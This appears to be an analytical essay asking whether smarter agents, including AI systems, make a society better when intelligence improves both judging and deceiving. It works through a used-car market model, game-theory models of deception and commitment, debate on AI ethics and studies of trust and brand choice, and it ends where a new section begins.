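# Whether smarter agents make a better society, given that they both judge and deceive better

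## The argument that better judgement and better deception cancel out

Members of a society often have to choose between things whose quality they cannot see directly, such as business partners, products, medical claims and candidates for office. A society tends to do well when its members choose well, and badly when others fool them. Intelligence, meaning the general ability to predict, plan and solve problems across tasks, seems to help people both choose well and fool each other. The cancelling argument is that these two effects offset each other, so that intelligence has no clear relation to how good a society is. The argument also applies to AI systems, where the same general ability is usually called "capability".

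The used-car market, which economists have long used to study trade between people with unequal information, illustrates the argument. Suppose that sellers in a town bring 100 cars to market each month, 50 of them sound and 50 with a failing gearbox. The sellers know which cars are failing, but buyers can only look at the paintwork, hear the engine and listen to the seller. Detection is telling the sound cars from the failing ones, which includes seeing through a seller's story. Deception is causing a false belief in another agent to one's own advantage, as when a seller claims that a worn gearbox is new. A seller who honestly misjudges his own gearbox is not deceiving anyone. Disguise is the part of deception that makes something bad look good, as when a seller pours in thick oil to stop the gearbox whining during a test drive.

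Suppose buyers mistake 15 of the 50 failing cars for sound ones, and then everybody in the town becomes smarter by the same amount. Buyers learn to read service records, and sellers learn which records buyers check and forge them. There is still no capability gap, meaning no difference in intelligence between the agent who deceives and the agent who judges. Whether the 15 rises, falls or stays the same depends on how far apart sound and failing cars now look to a buyer, measured in units of the buyer's noise, which is how much his reading of the same car varies from day to day. Psychologists call that distance discriminability, or d′.

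The outcome depends partly on things that have little to do with how clever people are. If a public register records each car's mileage at every inspection, a buyer can expose a false mileage with evidence the seller doesn't control. A claim about mileage then has high checkability, while the claim that the last owner drove gently has almost none. A seller can also offer a two-year warranty, which costs little if the car is sound and a lot if it is failing. This is a costly signal, an act that shows quality because it costs more for those who lack it. Inspecting and forging also take up people's time, so the town's welfare has to mean how well off its members are in total after subtracting what they spend on deceiving and checking.

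### The premises

In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A society is good to the extent that its members choose and reward good things.
2. Smarter agents detect good things better.
3. Smarter agents disguise bad things better.
4. The two effects are of similar size.

Therefore, intelligence has no clear relation to how good a society is.

The word "reward" matters in premise 1 because accurate choice affects what is on offer as well as who gets it. If buyers pay more for sound cars, owners have a reason to look after their gearboxes, and next year's market contains more sound cars. If failing cars fetch the same price, the owner of a sound one may do better to keep it.

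The phrase "to the extent that" is more troublesome. On a strict reading, only good choosing counts towards a good society. This is hard to believe, because a smarter town might invent a gearbox that does not fail, and its buyers would gain even if they judged cars no better than before. On a looser reading, choosing well is one cause of a good society among several. This is easy to accept, but the conclusion then no longer follows from the premises, since intelligence could help or harm society in ways that involve neither judging nor deceiving. A commenter in the forum discussion of *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* suggests, for example, that many failures of coordination come from people being stupid, not only from their being evil. The same commenter thinks that people are often irrational in antisocial ways because irrationality makes them better deceivers. If so, premise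 3 is less secure than it looks, because a liar who reasons more clearly may lose some of the sincerity that made him convincing.

Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives the usual reason for accepting premise 2, which is that a smarter person should, other things being equal, reason better, learn better and know more, about morality as about anything else. A popular statement of premise 3 appears in the magazine Nautilus, according to which more intelligent people tend to be better liars and to produce more convincing nonsense, but not to be better at recognising their own bias. The claim about bias is a problem for premise 2, because a buyer who has already fallen for a red convertible mostly needs to detect a fault in his own reasoning, and extra intelligence may give him little help with that. Premise 3 also concerns only how skilled sellers are at deceiving.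 How many buyers lose money depends on how often sellers use that skill, and a smarter seller with a reputation to protect might use it less.

The conclusion depends mainly on premise 4, which is the hardest of the four to support. The premise presumably assumes that judging and deceiving both rely on the ability to work out what another mind sees and expects, so that anyone who improves at one improves at the other. This may well be true, but it is no reason to think that the two improve equally. Training makes tennis players better at both serving and returning serve, but it doesn't follow that the server's share of the points stays fixed.

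### Three readings of "no clear relation"

The conclusion could mean any of three claims, and people who accept one often talk as if they had established another. *G* stands for how good the society is, and *I* for the level of intelligence its members share.

- **Exact cancellation.** *G* does not change as *I* rises (d*G*/d*I* = 0). Buyers misjudged 15 failing cars before everyone became smarter, and they misjudge 15 afterwards.
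- **Dependence on circumstances.** The sign of d*G*/d*I* differs from place to place. In a town with a mileage register the 15 falls to 8; in a town without one it rises to 22.
- **Ignorance.** d*G*/d*I* has some value, possibly a large one, and nobody has counted the cars.

Exact cancellation is a very specific claim, and not knowing how much intelligence helps judges or how much it helps deceivers is, if anything, a reason to doubt it. People usually reach it by listing the ways intelligence helps each side, finding no way to weigh one list against the other, and concluding that they balance. Suppose a person knows only that each of the two gains lies between 0 and 10 on a common scale, with every value equally likely and the gains independent of each other. The chance that the gains fall within one unit of each other is then 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²), and the chance that they match exactly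 is zero. This person should expect intelligence to make a difference, but cannot tell in which direction. The 19 per cent would be higher if the gains moved together because they come from the same faculty, but that is a substantive claim about how minds work and would need its own evidence.

Dependence on circumstances can also look like exact cancellation in real data. Suppose a researcher pooled twenty towns with a register and twenty without, and found that greater intelligence led to seven fewer misjudged cars in each town with a register and seven more in each town without one. The average change would be zero, and she might report that intelligence has no effect, when it had a considerable effect in all forty towns. This matters in practice because raising a society's intelligence does neither good nor harm through judging and deceiving if the effects always cancel exactly. If it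 does good or harm depending on circumstances such as the register, then it is more useful to debate those circumstances.

### Four senses of a good society

"Good", like "no clear relation", can mean several things. It can mean that a society's members make accurate choices, so that buyers can tell sound cars from failing ones. It can mean that total welfare is high, or that members have good character and would not cheat a buyer even if they could. It can also mean that the society treats outsiders well. Outsiders are those who don't belong to the society but are affected by its members' actions, such as customers from the next town, foreigners and animals.

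These are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but two cases show that they can occur separately. In the first, five car dealers form a cartel, agree on a high price, and are perfectly honest with each other about what they sell and charge. In the second, people tell harmless lies all day. They praise dull speeches and bad stew, and claim to be busy when they would rather stay at home.

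| Sense of "good" | The honest cartel | The society of harmless lies |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate choices | High among the five dealers | A little lower on trivial matters, unchanged on serious ones |
| Total welfare | High for the dealers, lower for the town as a whole | About the same, perhaps slightly higher |
| Good character | Truthful to colleagues, indifferent to customers | Disputed: considerate on one view of ethics, dishonest on a stricter one |
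| Treatment of outsiders | Bad, since customers overpay | Nothing follows either way |

The cartel is a counterexample to premise 1 unless "society" means only the five dealers. It also shows that better detection can do harm. A cartel is vulnerable to members who secretly undercut the agreed price, and smarter dealers would catch them sooner, so the high price would last longer. Customers need not believe anything false, because the dealers could print the fixed price on every windscreen. The harm to the town therefore doesn't depend on deception, and an argument that weighs only better detection against better deception would miss it.

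Harmless lies also complicate the argument, because seeing through them may make people worse off. Many of them are not deception as defined above, since the person who holds the false belief is the one who gains from it. If everyone became smart enough to see through compliments, cooks would lose the small pleasure of being flattered, but they might also start cooking better. It is not obvious which effect matters more, so whether more accurate beliefs raise or lower welfare is an empirical question.

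Premise 1 is true almost by definition if "good" means accurate choices. If "good" means welfare, the premise is a plausible generalisation with exceptions, and it is little help with character or outsiders. Most people who worry about the cancelling argument presumably care about welfare, but experimenters can count accurate choices, and it is risky to infer welfare from accuracy. Suppose that after everyone becomes smarter, used-car buyers still misjudge 15 failing cars but spend six hours inspecting each of the 100 cars instead of two. Their choices are exactly as accurate as before, and the town has lost 400 hours a month.

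### Rival views of intelligence and goodness

The macroeconomist Scott Sumner thinks that agents tend to become more ethical as they become more intelligent. He defended this view at LessOnline, a 2025 gathering of bloggers, in a conversation with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares and in a recorded debate, Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). If he is right, the cancelling argument fails because its premises leave out how often agents want to deceive. Smarter sellers could hide a failing gearbox more easily but would want to less often.

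*Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), a reply on the Bayesian Investor blog, splits Sumner's view into two claims. The first is that the entities that come to dominate the world will be cooperative, partly because their ethics will be at least as advanced as ours. The blogger gives this a probability above 90 per cent. The second is that those entities will cooperate with humans, and on this point the blogger is only weakly reassured. In the terms used above, the first claim is about welfare among insiders and the second is about the treatment of outsiders, who might include humans.

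The blogger separates the gains from cooperation from changes in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account, mainly because of how each is measured. Economists can track the gains from cooperation by fairly objective criteria such as GDP and life expectancy. Changes in the moral circle can be judged only by present-day morality, and by that standard any history that led to present-day morality will look like progress, even a history of passing fads. This seems right, and it makes Sumner's historical trend considerably weaker evidence about outsiders.

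The other support in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* is more impressionistic. The blogger compares how people treat cats and chickens. People mostly know the ethical objections to factory farming, yet they seem to respond more to the price of meat. The blogger's impression is that growing wealth has improved the treatment of animals a little while growing intelligence has not, but the blogger gives no data for this. An example on Sumner's side is no stronger. The blogger grants that the animal kingdom shows a similar trend, as when single cells joined to form multicellular organisms. Those cells had almost no intelligence, so the example shows that cooperation can grow but shows little about what intelligence contributes to it.

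In *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025), the same blogger reports Sumner's fuller position, which follows the philosopher Richard Rorty. Rorty rejected moral truths independent of human society but allowed that moral claims could be true in a weaker, historically contingent way. Sumner infers from this that an AI built by Nazis would empathise with Jews more if its makers had failed to align it with their values than if they had succeeded. The blogger answers that this probably depends on contradictions within Nazi morality, which a clever reasoner could find and resolve, whereas a consistent but cruel morality would have none.

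The blogger also offers an alternative explanation of why moral circles grow, which is that people treat some animals well partly to show other people that they are cooperative. Kindness to dogs does this better than kindness to octopuses, because dogs can show gratitude and neighbours notice. A superintelligence has no obvious reason to send such signals. A further objection, that psychopaths can empathise but usually choose not to, rests on a chatbot's summary of expert opinion and should carry little weight.

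Sumner is not the only example. Dung cites an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. This pattern is consistent with the idea that clever people see through bad causes, but it also has other possible explanations. The regime persecuted many of these scientists or their colleagues, and people don't need unusual moral insight to oppose a government that is trying to expel them.

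Phil Goetz takes the opposite view in his post *Intelligence as a bad*. Based on a simulation of evolving cooperation, he treats intelligence as an externality like pollution, which benefits its owner at a cost to everyone else, though he adds that most of what people value requires intelligence. One commenter replied that smarter humans have been bad for the species they hunt but good for other humans, which again places the harm on outsiders.

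The cancelling argument also has a better-known relative, the Orthogonality Thesis, which Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong developed in writing about AI. It states that a highly intelligent agent could have more or less any final goal. The two are easy to confuse because both deny a simple link between being smart and being good. But the thesis is about which agents are possible, and intelligence and good behaviour could still be strongly correlated among the agents that actually exist. The cancelling argument is about what happens when all the agents in a society become more skilled but keep the same motives. Aaronson has objected that anyone who accepts the thesis in practice cannot regard education as a way to make people morally better. The commenter in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* was content with that conclusion, and expressed surprise that academics thought college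 made their students more ethical.

### What people assume about intelligent machines

There is good evidence of what people believe about intelligence and morality, whether or not they are right. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. Myers and Everett preregistered all nine, filing their designs and analysis plans before they collected the data. In the basic version, participants read about an agent, a man (Tom) or an AI (OmegaAI), learned that experts had rated its intelligence as very low or extremely high, and then said how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected it to be. In other versions, they rated an unintelligent agent, read that a pill or a breakthrough in machine learning had made it vastly smarter, and rated it again.

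Participants expected the smarter agent to be more moral. In the before-and-after version with 739 participants, the increase in intelligence raised both agents' morality ratings on a seven-point scale, the AI's by 0.89 points more than Tom's.

This result might be harmless, since understanding moral norms takes some intelligence and participants could have meant only that a smarter agent would understand them better. Myers and Everett ran further studies in which they defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve one's goals whatever they are, and asked separately about moral competence (knowing the norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, explaining a judgement) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). High intelligence had its largest effect on expected competence, where it accounted for half of the variation that other factors left unexplained,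 compared with 16 per cent for motivation. But participants also expected smarter agents to be more morally motivated, by 1.07 standard deviations for an AI and 0.56 for Tom. Trust in the AI rose by 1.05 standard deviations, while trust in Tom did not reliably change.

Perceived danger did not consistently fall as trust rose. The last study asked 365 people directly how a leap in intelligence would change the agent, and they expected both the AI and Tom to become more trustworthy and more dangerous. In the other studies, greater intelligence sometimes raised perceived danger, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect on it.

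The participants came mainly from Britain and judged imaginary agents in short written descriptions. Because the descriptions said little about the agents beyond their intelligence, participants may have relied on it more than they would when judging a real machine. Earlier research on humans with artificially enhanced brains found the reverse, with people judging those with superhuman abilities to be less moral. Within these limits, the finding is consistent across several study designs, but it shows how people judge machines and gives no evidence that smarter machines have better motives. Myers and Everett cite other research in which more capable AI systems match human moral intuitions more closely, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. On their account, people may be roughly right to infer morality from intelligence in current systems, but the inference would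 not hold for a capable system without that training.

The inference still bears on premise 2, because it affects how people judge. A buyer who takes a seller's cleverness as a sign of good intentions is less guarded with the sellers best able to exploit him. Going by the trust ratings, people would make this mistake more readily with an artificial seller than with a human one.

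## A model of judging against disguise

Premise 4 is that better judging and better disguise offset each other, and a small model can show exactly what that requires. The model is only an illustration, with about the simplest equations that will work and numbers that are made up rather than fitted to data. It can show what follows if the two abilities grow at certain rates, but not what those rates are.

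### Accuracy when everyone is equally intelligent

A buyer looks over a used car and forms an overall impression, represented here as a single number. Sound cars make a better impression on average than failing ones, and Δ (delta) is the difference between the two averages. The buyer's noise is the standard deviation of his impressions of the same car, and d′ is Δ divided by that noise.

Let *k* stand for the intelligence of everyone in the town, buyers and sellers alike. At the start *k* is 1 and the noise is also 1. As *k* rises, buyers read cars more steadily, and their noise shrinks to *k*^(−*a*). Sellers hide faults better, and the visible distance between sound and failing cars shrinks to Δ·*k*^(−*b*). Dividing the distance by the noise gives

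d′ = Δ·*k*^(−*b*) / *k*^(−*a*) = Δ·*k*^(*a*−*b*)

The exponent *a* measures how much intelligence helps judges, and *b* measures how much it helps deceivers. If *a* is 1, doubling *k* halves the buyer's noise. If *a* is 0.5, doubling *k* cuts the noise by about 29 per cent. If *a* is 0, doubling *k* has no effect on the noise. The exponent *b* affects the visible distance in the same way.

Suppose half the cars are sound and the buyer accepts every car whose impression lies above the midpoint between the two averages. He then judges a share Φ(d′/2) of the cars correctly, where Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 50 per cent, Φ(1) is 84 per cent and Φ(2) is 98 per cent. The formula uses d′/2 because each average lies half of d′ from the midpoint, and the buyer misjudges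 a car only when noise pushes his impression to the other side.

With Δ = 1, accuracy at the start is Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent. The buyer accepts about 15 of the town's 50 failing cars and rejects about 15 sound ones. The table shows the results after *k* doubles.

| Exponents | d′ | Accuracy | Failing cars that pass as sound, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 | 1.41 | 76% | 12 |
| *a* = *b* | 1 | 69% | 15 |
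| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1 | 0.71 | 64% | 18 |

Exact cancellation therefore requires *a* = *b*. Under premises 2 and 3, intelligence helps both sides, but not necessarily equally.

The cancelling argument depends on the sign of *a* − *b*, which does not change with the scale used to measure intelligence. This matters because "doubling intelligence" has no agreed meaning. An IQ of 140, for example, is not twice an IQ of 70 in any useful sense. If another scale counts the same change as a quadrupling, both exponents halve, so the difference between them shrinks but the larger one is still larger.

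Nearly equal exponents would be hard to tell from equal ones. If *a* exceeds *b* by 0.1, doubling *k* raises accuracy from 69 to 70 per cent, a difference few studies of people could detect. A thousandfold increase in *k* would double d′ and raise accuracy to 84 per cent. So judging and disguise might seem to cancel out among people, who differ only moderately in intelligence, but not among agents who differ far more.

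The exponents may also vary between markets. A public mileage register, for example, lowers *b*. In this model, the "dependence on circumstances" reading means that *a* − *b* is positive in some markets and negative in others.

Even with equal exponents, buyers stay 69 per cent accurate only if they know how much better sellers have become at disguise. If sound cars sit at 1 and undisguised failing cars at 0, the buyer's cut-off starts at 0.5. When *k* doubles with *a* = *b* = 1, the noise falls to 0.5, but disguise lifts the average failing car to 0.5, so the right cut-off is now 0.75. A buyer who moves his cut-off there is as accurate as before. If he leaves it at 0.5 because he expects failing cars to look as they used to, he still judges 67 per cent of cars correctly, but 25 of the 50 failing cars get past him instead of 15.

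### The shared level and the capability gap

So far buyers and sellers have been equally intelligent. Let the observer have intelligence *k*ₒ and the deceiver *k*_d, so that

d′ = Δ·*k*ₒ^*a* / *k*_d^*b*

The next table again starts from 69 per cent and shows the effect of doubling the intelligence of both sides, the buyer alone, or the seller alone. The exponents add up to 1.5 in every row.

| Exponents | Both doubled | Buyer alone | Seller alone |
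|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| *a* = *b* = 0.75 | 69% | 80% | 62% |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1 | 64% | 76% | 60% |

A smarter seller facing an unchanged buyer lowers accuracy in every row, including the row where shared intelligence raises it. A little algebra explains this. Let *L* be the shared level, defined as √(*k*ₒ·*k*_d), and let *g* be the capability gap, defined as *k*_d/*k*ₒ, so that *g* = 2 means the deceiver is twice as intelligent as the observer. Substituting gives

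d′ = Δ·*L*^(*a*−*b*) / *g*^((*a*+*b*)/2)

The effect of the shared level, *L*, depends on the difference between the exponents, and the effect of the gap, *g*, depends on their average. If the exponents are equal, *L* has no effect, while *g* keeps its full effect. For example, when both exponents are 0.75 and the seller is twice as intelligent as the buyer, accuracy falls to 62 per cent whether both are dull or brilliant.

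Evidence that clever people fool less clever ones shows only that *a* + *b* is positive, which nobody disputes, so it doesn't bear on premise 4. To learn about *a* − *b*, a researcher has to raise the intelligence of judges and deceivers together.

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) presents an economic model in which people can deceive only those with a lower cognitive level. Each member of a large population has a set of preferences and a cognitive level, which is a whole number. Higher levels reduce a person's payoff more. When two people of different levels meet, the one with the higher level has some chance of deceiving the other. If he succeeds, he sees exactly what his victim wants and can make the victim believe anything about what he is going to do. If he fails, or if the two have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and neither deceives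 the other. Types with higher payoffs then spread through the population, either by inheritance or because newcomers imitate them.

Heller and Mohlin use one number for both deceiving and seeing through deception, because they expect anyone who is good at one to be good at the other. They acknowledge that a perfect correlation is a simplification. Their assumption is not the same as *a* = *b*. Raising two people's levels equally doesn't change which of them can deceive the other, but it may change how often he succeeds, because the chance of deception can depend on both levels. Equals in their model never fool each other, whereas in the d′ model 31 per cent of cars are still misjudged at the start when buyers and sellers are equally intelligent.

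The main result is that any stable population must behave efficiently, meaning that its members get the largest possible total payoff, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs. The proof rests partly on what game theorists call the secret handshake. Suppose the people at the highest level treated each other inefficiently. A newcomer who cooperated with his own kind and otherwise copied them would earn more than they do, and his type would spread.

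Whether a stable population exists depends on how much deception costs. Heller and Mohlin divide the cost of each higher cognitive level by the probability that an agent at that level deceives one at the lowest level. The smallest of these ratios is the effective cost of deception. In games where people can punish a partner, efficient behaviour is stable only if the gain from cheating is below that cost. Suppose that cheating a cooperative partner gains 2, and that the only higher level worth considering costs 1.5. If that level fools people half the time, the effective cost is 3 and cooperation survives. If it fools them nine times in ten, the effective cost is 1.67 and agents do better by cheating. Since no inefficient outcome is stable either, such a population never settles down, and an arms race in cleverness can continue indefinitely.

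When a population does settle, everyone in it has the lowest cognitive level. This doesn't necessarily count against intelligence in general. In one of Heller and Mohlin's two interpretations of the cost of a higher level, learning to outwit people takes time away from other problems. The level then measures skill at deceiving people and detecting deception, and a population at the lowest level could still be excellent at other work, such as building gearboxes.

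### Constant accuracy with changing welfare

If *a* equals *b*, accuracy stays at 69 per cent however intelligent the town becomes. The town's welfare can still change, because it also depends on how much a right or wrong choice matters.

Suppose a buyer gains 1 when he accepts a sound car, loses 1 when he accepts a failing one, and gains or loses nothing when he refuses. Half the cars are sound, and he judges 69.1 per cent of each kind correctly, so he accepts a sound car 34.6 per cent of the time (half of 69.1) and a failing one 15.4 per cent of the time. His average result is 0.346 − 0.154, or 0.19 per car. With the same accuracy, his average doubles to 0.38 if both stakes double, but falls to 0.04 if only the loss doubles. If the loss exceeds about 2.2, he would do better to refuse every car.

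We have no reason to expect the stakes to stay fixed as intelligence rises. A smarter town may well build machines that do more good when they work and more damage when they fail. Whether the good or the damage grows faster depends on engineering, and equal exponents don't determine the answer.

The buyer could also respond to a doubled loss by becoming more cautious. With d′ = 1, his best policy is to raise his cut-off by about 0.69, so that he accepts 42 per cent of the sound cars and only 12 per cent of the failing ones. His accuracy falls from 69 to 65 per cent because he turns away more sound cars, but his average result rises from 0.04 to 0.10. Judging the town by the accuracy of its choices would therefore show a decline even though its buyers were choosing more sensibly.

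Cleverness also lowers welfare directly, because being clever uses resources. Heller and Mohlin illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, where one player wins what the other loses. They describe a stable population with several cognitive levels. Players at higher levels beat those below them, but the extra resources they use to be cleverer cancel out their winnings. Because winnings and losses add up to zero, the average member is worse off by exactly the average amount of resources used on being clever.

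The share of good candidates can matter more than any of this. At the original stakes, raising accuracy from 69 to 76 per cent lifts the average result from 0.19 to 0.26. Raising the share of sound cars from 50 to 80 per cent, with accuracy still at 69 per cent, lifts the average to 0.49. The model has so far treated that share as given, although premise 1 suggests that it should depend on how well people choose.

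### When the share of honest people can change

The economist Robert Frank proposed a way for honesty to spread among self-interested people. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, starts by observing that a blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, yet people who need someone to trust will prefer a partner known to blush. He is addressing the problem of commitment, which arises because many profitable arrangements require a person to bind himself now to something he will later want to get out of. A dealer who promises to fix any fault that appears within a year will be tempted to ignore a customer who calls in the eleventh month. If customers can tell that he would feel too guilty to do that, he will get more business. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, a review of Frank's book on the subject, explains that anger can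 help in a similar way, since few people will cheat someone who is sure to retaliate, even to his own detriment.

A worked example shows how the share of honest people reaches a stable level. People meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Each earns 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, he earns 6 and the other earns 0. Cooperators have a conscience and stay honest even when cheating would earn them more, while defectors always cheat. A cooperator can give up *c* of his earnings to scrutinize others, which lets him tell the two types apart and be sure of finding another cooperator.

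Call the share of cooperators *h*. A cooperator who skips the scrutiny and takes the first partner who comes along earns 4 with probability *h* and otherwise nothing, an average of 4*h*. One who pays for scrutiny earns 4 − *c*. The two are equal when

*h* = 1 − *c*/4

If the share of cooperators, *h*, is above 1 − *c*/4, cooperators lose more by scrutinizing others than they gain, so they stop. A defector then earns 6 from each cooperator and 2 from each fellow defector, an average of 2 + 4*h*. This is always 2 more than an unguarded cooperator earns, so defectors multiply. If the share is below 1 − *c*/4, cooperators scrutinize others and deal only with each other, earning 4 − *c*. Defectors can deal only with other defectors and earn 2. Cooperators therefore multiply if *c* is below 2, and their share settles at 1 − *c*/4. If *c* is above 2, cooperation collapses, because a cooperator who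 scrutinizes others earns less than 2 and one who doesn't always earns less than a defector.

| Cost of scrutiny | Share of cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 75% | 3 |
| 1.5 | 62.5% | 2.5 |
| Above 2 | 0% | 2 |

The average payoff is 4 − *c* because cooperators earn that much at the resting point, and the population can only be at rest if defectors earn the same. As *c* rises past 2, the honest share of the population falls from half to zero, but the average payoff barely changes because scrutiny already cancels the whole benefit of cooperating. The fall in honesty therefore matters far more if a society is judged by its members' character than if it is judged by their welfare.

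In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short summary of the argument, Frank imagines defectors born with a letter D on their foreheads. They could deal only with each other and would die out. Real defectors survive because checking everyone's character takes a lot of effort, and the more effort it takes, the more defectors there are.

We can derive *c*, the effort of scrutiny in this example, from the d′ model. An observer who averages several independent looks divides his noise by the square root of the number of looks. With d′ = 1, sixteen looks give an effective d′ of 4 and an accuracy of 98 per cent, which is close enough to certainty here. To reach the same accuracy, he needs eight looks with d′ = 1.41 and thirty-two with d′ = 0.71. If each look takes the same effort, *c* is proportional to 1/d′², or to *k*^(2(*b*−*a*)).

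If sixteen looks cost 1, 75 per cent of people are honest at the start. If everyone's intelligence then doubles, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the cost falls to 0.5 and the honest share rises to 87.5 per cent. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the cost rises to 2 and cooperation is at the point of collapse. Accuracy on a single look moves only from 69 per cent to 76 in the first case and 64 in the second, but the response of honest people makes the effect of intelligence larger than these changes alone would suggest.

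Near the threshold, the share of honest people can change sharply even when the gains in judging and deceiving almost cancel. If the cost starts at 1.9, where 52.5 per cent of people are honest, and *b* exceeds *a* by 0.05, doubling everyone's intelligence lowers single-look accuracy by less than one percentage point. But it also raises the cost to 2.04, and honesty disappears. The average payoff falls only from 2.1 to 2.

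These figures depend on each look bringing new information. A forged service record is the same on every visit, so extra looks at it are useless. Detecting that kind of disguise through scrutiny would take more effort than the formula implies, and might not be possible at all.

### Whether honesty stays hard to fake

The commitment model assumes that anyone who makes the effort to scrutinize others learns the truth about them. But a defector could learn to fake the signs of a conscience, such as blushing. Heller and Mohlin raise this objection against the whole family of models to which Frank's belongs. A mimic who signals a taste for cooperation and then cheats gets the benefits of a conscience without the disadvantages. They cite several studies in which how well people can observe each other's preferences determines which ones survive. They also quote the economists Robson and Samuelson,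 who wrote in 2011 that "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible". Robson and Samuelson pointed to mimicry among animals and to people who make their way in life by misleading others about their feelings.

Frank's answer, as Collins reports it, is that people rely on emotional signs because they are hard to fake. If a sign were easy to copy, others would stop trusting it, and copying it would gain nothing. This is a reasonable explanation of why the signs people trust today are fairly reliable. It is much weaker as a prediction about smarter people, because a sign that is hard to fake at one level of intelligence may be easy to fake at a higher one. People might then find new signs, but whether they would find them faster than fakers learned to copy them again depends on how *a* compares with *b*.

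Collins himself doubts that trustworthiness is hard to fake even now, and points out that many psychopaths can appear trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may fail to take over because others find them out too often, so that one successful fraud spoils their later opportunities. If so, reputation holds cheats back more than the visible emotion that Frank emphasizes. This criticism seems fair, though the two mechanisms can operate together, since people can still read a stranger's face when they know nothing about his record.

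In *Why do people cooperate?*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (2006) calls the belief that people can reliably read each other's intentions the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He says that newspapers are full of accounts of successful deceit, and that Charles Darwin considered the belief at length and rejected it for much the same reasons as modern game theorists.

Frank's model predicts successful fraud, so newspaper reports of it are weaker evidence against the model than they seem. In the example above, a quarter of the population cheats when scrutiny costs 1, and some of those cheats must succeed or they would not persist. To refute the model, a critic would have to show that the signs of honesty carry no information, or that reading them costs more than it is worth. Newspapers provide little evidence for either claim, because they seldom report the deals that went well.

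Binmore's stronger argument is that cooperation has another explanation. Most people deal with the same neighbours and colleagues repeatedly, so even a selfish person can find it worthwhile to cooperate if others will punish him for cheating. Somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory, and on this account they do so out of habits formed in ordinary life. The habit fades as they gain experience of games in which each player can contribute to a common pot. Binmore cites two independent surveys of such experiments, both of which found that about 90 per cent of subjects end up contributing nothing.

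He supports this with an anthropologist's account of the Orma in East Africa, who contributed generously to a common pot in an experiment that had no penalty for holding back. Her research assistants had recognised the game at once as the *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money from villagers for projects such as a school. Villagers enforce the real custom strictly, and she suggested that the game had prompted the same behaviour.

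These findings count against the idea that most people have a fixed disposition to be generous to strangers. They test Frank's model less directly, because his cooperators need to know whom they are dealing with, and players in such experiments usually can't see each other. An unguarded cooperator does badly among strangers in Frank's model too. A more direct test would let people meet before they play and then measure how well they predict who will cheat.

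If Binmore is right, the cost *c* is mainly the cost of finding out what a person did last time, and it depends more on gossip and records than on reading faces. Intelligence would then affect the honest share mainly by changing how easily people can falsify a record.

Even reliable signs of character would not always help society. A seller who visibly flies into a rage at a low offer, and would rather lose the sale than accept it, gets a better price than a calm one. His commitment is as genuine as that of the dealer who would feel guilty about ignoring the telephone, and buyers recognize it just as accurately. But the extra money he gets comes entirely from the buyer, and when a buyer misjudges his temper, they lose a sale that would have benefited them both.

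## Whether smarter agents judge goodness better

Premise 2 is that smarter agents are better at detecting good things. "Good things" covers products, people and moral causes, and someone who is good at judging one may be poor at judging another. Unlike a bottle of aspirin, a dishonest business partner can change his story to suit the person judging him. Moral causes raise a further difficulty because a person can recognise a good one and do nothing about it.

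### Judging products

In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for 100 tablets of its own brand, which had the same dose of the same active ingredient. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) investigated whether people who know more about medicine pay the difference. They combined American households' purchase records from 2004 to 2011 with a survey of each main shopper's knowledge, field of study and occupation. To separate the effect of knowledge from those of income and choice of shop, they compared shoppers who used the same chain in the same area and quarter, and adjusted for income and other characteristics.

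The average household chose store brands for 74 per cent of its headache remedies, and pharmacists chose them for 91 per cent. Shoppers who could name the active ingredient in every brand they were asked about were 19 percentage points more likely to buy a store brand than shoppers who could name none. Bronnenberg and colleagues treat the experts' choices as correct, assuming that a brand is worth as much to an informed buyer as to an uninformed one. That assumption could be wrong if believing in Bayer makes it work better, and painkillers do have placebo effects that depend on the brand.

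With that reservation, the study is good evidence that people who know more judge better. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, which it didn't measure. The nearest substitute is a college education, which raised the chance of buying a store brand by 4 percentage points, while being a pharmacist or physician raised it by 15. Nurses knew far more about headache remedies than lawyers did, though they had less schooling. Among shoppers who knew every ingredient and thought store brands were as safe as name brands, education and occupation made almost no difference.

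The knowledge also stayed mostly within its own field. Chefs bought store brands for 77 per cent of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60 per cent for the average shopper, but health workers showed no such preference. Chefs did buy more store-brand headache remedies, so some of their knowledge may have carried over to medicines.

Intelligence presumably makes facts easier to learn, which would support premise 2. But a clever lawyer who has never wondered what is in a headache remedy will still overpay for it by $4.30. There is also a limit to what better judgement can correct. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the probability of buying the national brand by only 2 per cent on average, because even experts will pay extra for national brands of most foods.

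### Judging people who may be lying

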